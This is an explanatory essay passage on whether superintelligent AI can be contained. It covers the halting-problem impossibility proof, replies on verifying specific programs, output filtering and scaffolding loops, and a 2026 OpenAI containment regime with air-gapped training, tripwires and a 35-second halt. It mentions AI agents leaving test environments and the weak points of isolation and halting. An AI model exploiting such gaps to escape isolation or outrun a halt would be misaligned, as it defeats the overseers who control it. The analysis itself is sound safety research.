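It would be safer to have a computer decide in advance whether an AI will do harm. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no procedure can do this correctly for every program. The proof relies on the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. If one could, somebody could write a program that used the procedure to predict its own behaviour and then did the opposite.

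Suppose, then, that someone has a perfect harm checker. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things in order:

1. It runs T on I, with no connection to the outside world.
2. If T stops, it does something harmful.

The new program does harm if T stops, and otherwise never reaches the harmful second step. A perfect harm checker could therefore determine whether T stops. This would work for any T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect harm checker can exist.

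To apply this to AI, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as input. They conclude that no procedure can both stop such a machine whenever it would do harm and let it act whenever it would not.

The theorem rules out a perfect way to decide when a machine may act on the world. It does not show, despite the paper's title, that a superintelligence would escape from a locked room. The proof even assumes that isolation works, since T has to run without affecting anyone.

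### What people can still verify

The theorem also leaves open whether people can verify one particular program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. Engineers have formally verified software as complicated as an operating system. CSER adds that developers could design even a very capable AI so that it does not run arbitrary programs.

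Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but doubt that it could work for a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty. CSER also accepts that a complex program may be hard to predict in practice, even if nothing in principle rules out predicting it.

Another option is to limit how long a program can run. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) note that an ordinary neural network performs a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always stops. If the inputs also have a fixed length, a tester could in principle try them all and check every output. This is infeasible for a language model, because a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms.

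It is much easier to check each answer as it appears and replace any that fails with a harmless default, such as "no answer". This works only as well as the rule for judging answers, and nobody has a reliable rule for deciding whether an unfamiliar design will harm society. Melo and colleagues also warn that putting a model in a loop, as scaffolding does, can undo the guarantee. The rule applies to single answers, but the loop may run indefinitely, and many acceptable steps could together produce something harmful. Limiting the number of steps ensures that the loop ends, but someone still has to judge what it does before then.

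A developer can also reject anything that nobody has verified. Suppose 900 of 1,000 programs are harmless, and a checker can prove this for 300 of them. If the developer runs only those 300, they will run none of the 100 harmful programs, provided the definition of harm is right. They will also reject 600 harmless ones. The theorem allows such a checker because it only has to be right about the programs it approves.

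A developer who can't accept that drawback has to tolerate some errors. Alfonseca and colleagues think the error rate could be made arbitrarily small but never zero. The Scientist AI's guardrail is a practical example, since it releases answers based on estimated risk rather than proof.

### Containment in late 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company controls its most advanced models from training to release. These models are trained to act, so they need more containment than a pure predictor. The Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞 summarizes the measures in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm.

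OpenAI trains its frontier models without a live internet connection. It restricts what each model can access, runs the work in virtual machines, and separates the whole group of computers from the internet. Teams of its strongest models continually test these barriers. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts security staff and stops the job automatically.

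This follows much of what Babcock and colleagues recommended, including layers and tripwires. Continual testing is also better than a single inspection, because the installation and the models keep changing. But testing shows only that the barriers withstand the testers' attempts to breach them, and a later model may be more capable than the testers.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the output also stops. The 日本時事新聞 report attributes the 35 seconds to temporarily stored permissions and says OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay.

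OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem. If each produced 100 tokens a second, together they could produce 35 million tokens in the 35 seconds before stopping. Noticing a problem and deciding to intervene would take additional time. A quick halt therefore works best as an addition to isolation, which limits what the agents can affect in the meantime.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that AI agents have left their test environments. European regulators are responding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as a goal the company is still working toward, because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than aviation or nuclear power.

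A pure predictor needs less containment during training because its probabilities go only to the program that calculates its loss. Bengio and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier work on how to contain an oracle that is already superintelligent. They would train the Predictor in isolation, in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences.

Isolation is also hardest to maintain once people want to use the system. Before releasing a model, OpenAI lets employees use it for ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. At that stage, the company relies less on isolation and more on alignment, monitoring, and classifiers that block dangerous requests. The hospital would face similar pressure to loosen its predictor's isolation as soon as a doctor wanted to read the answers at home.
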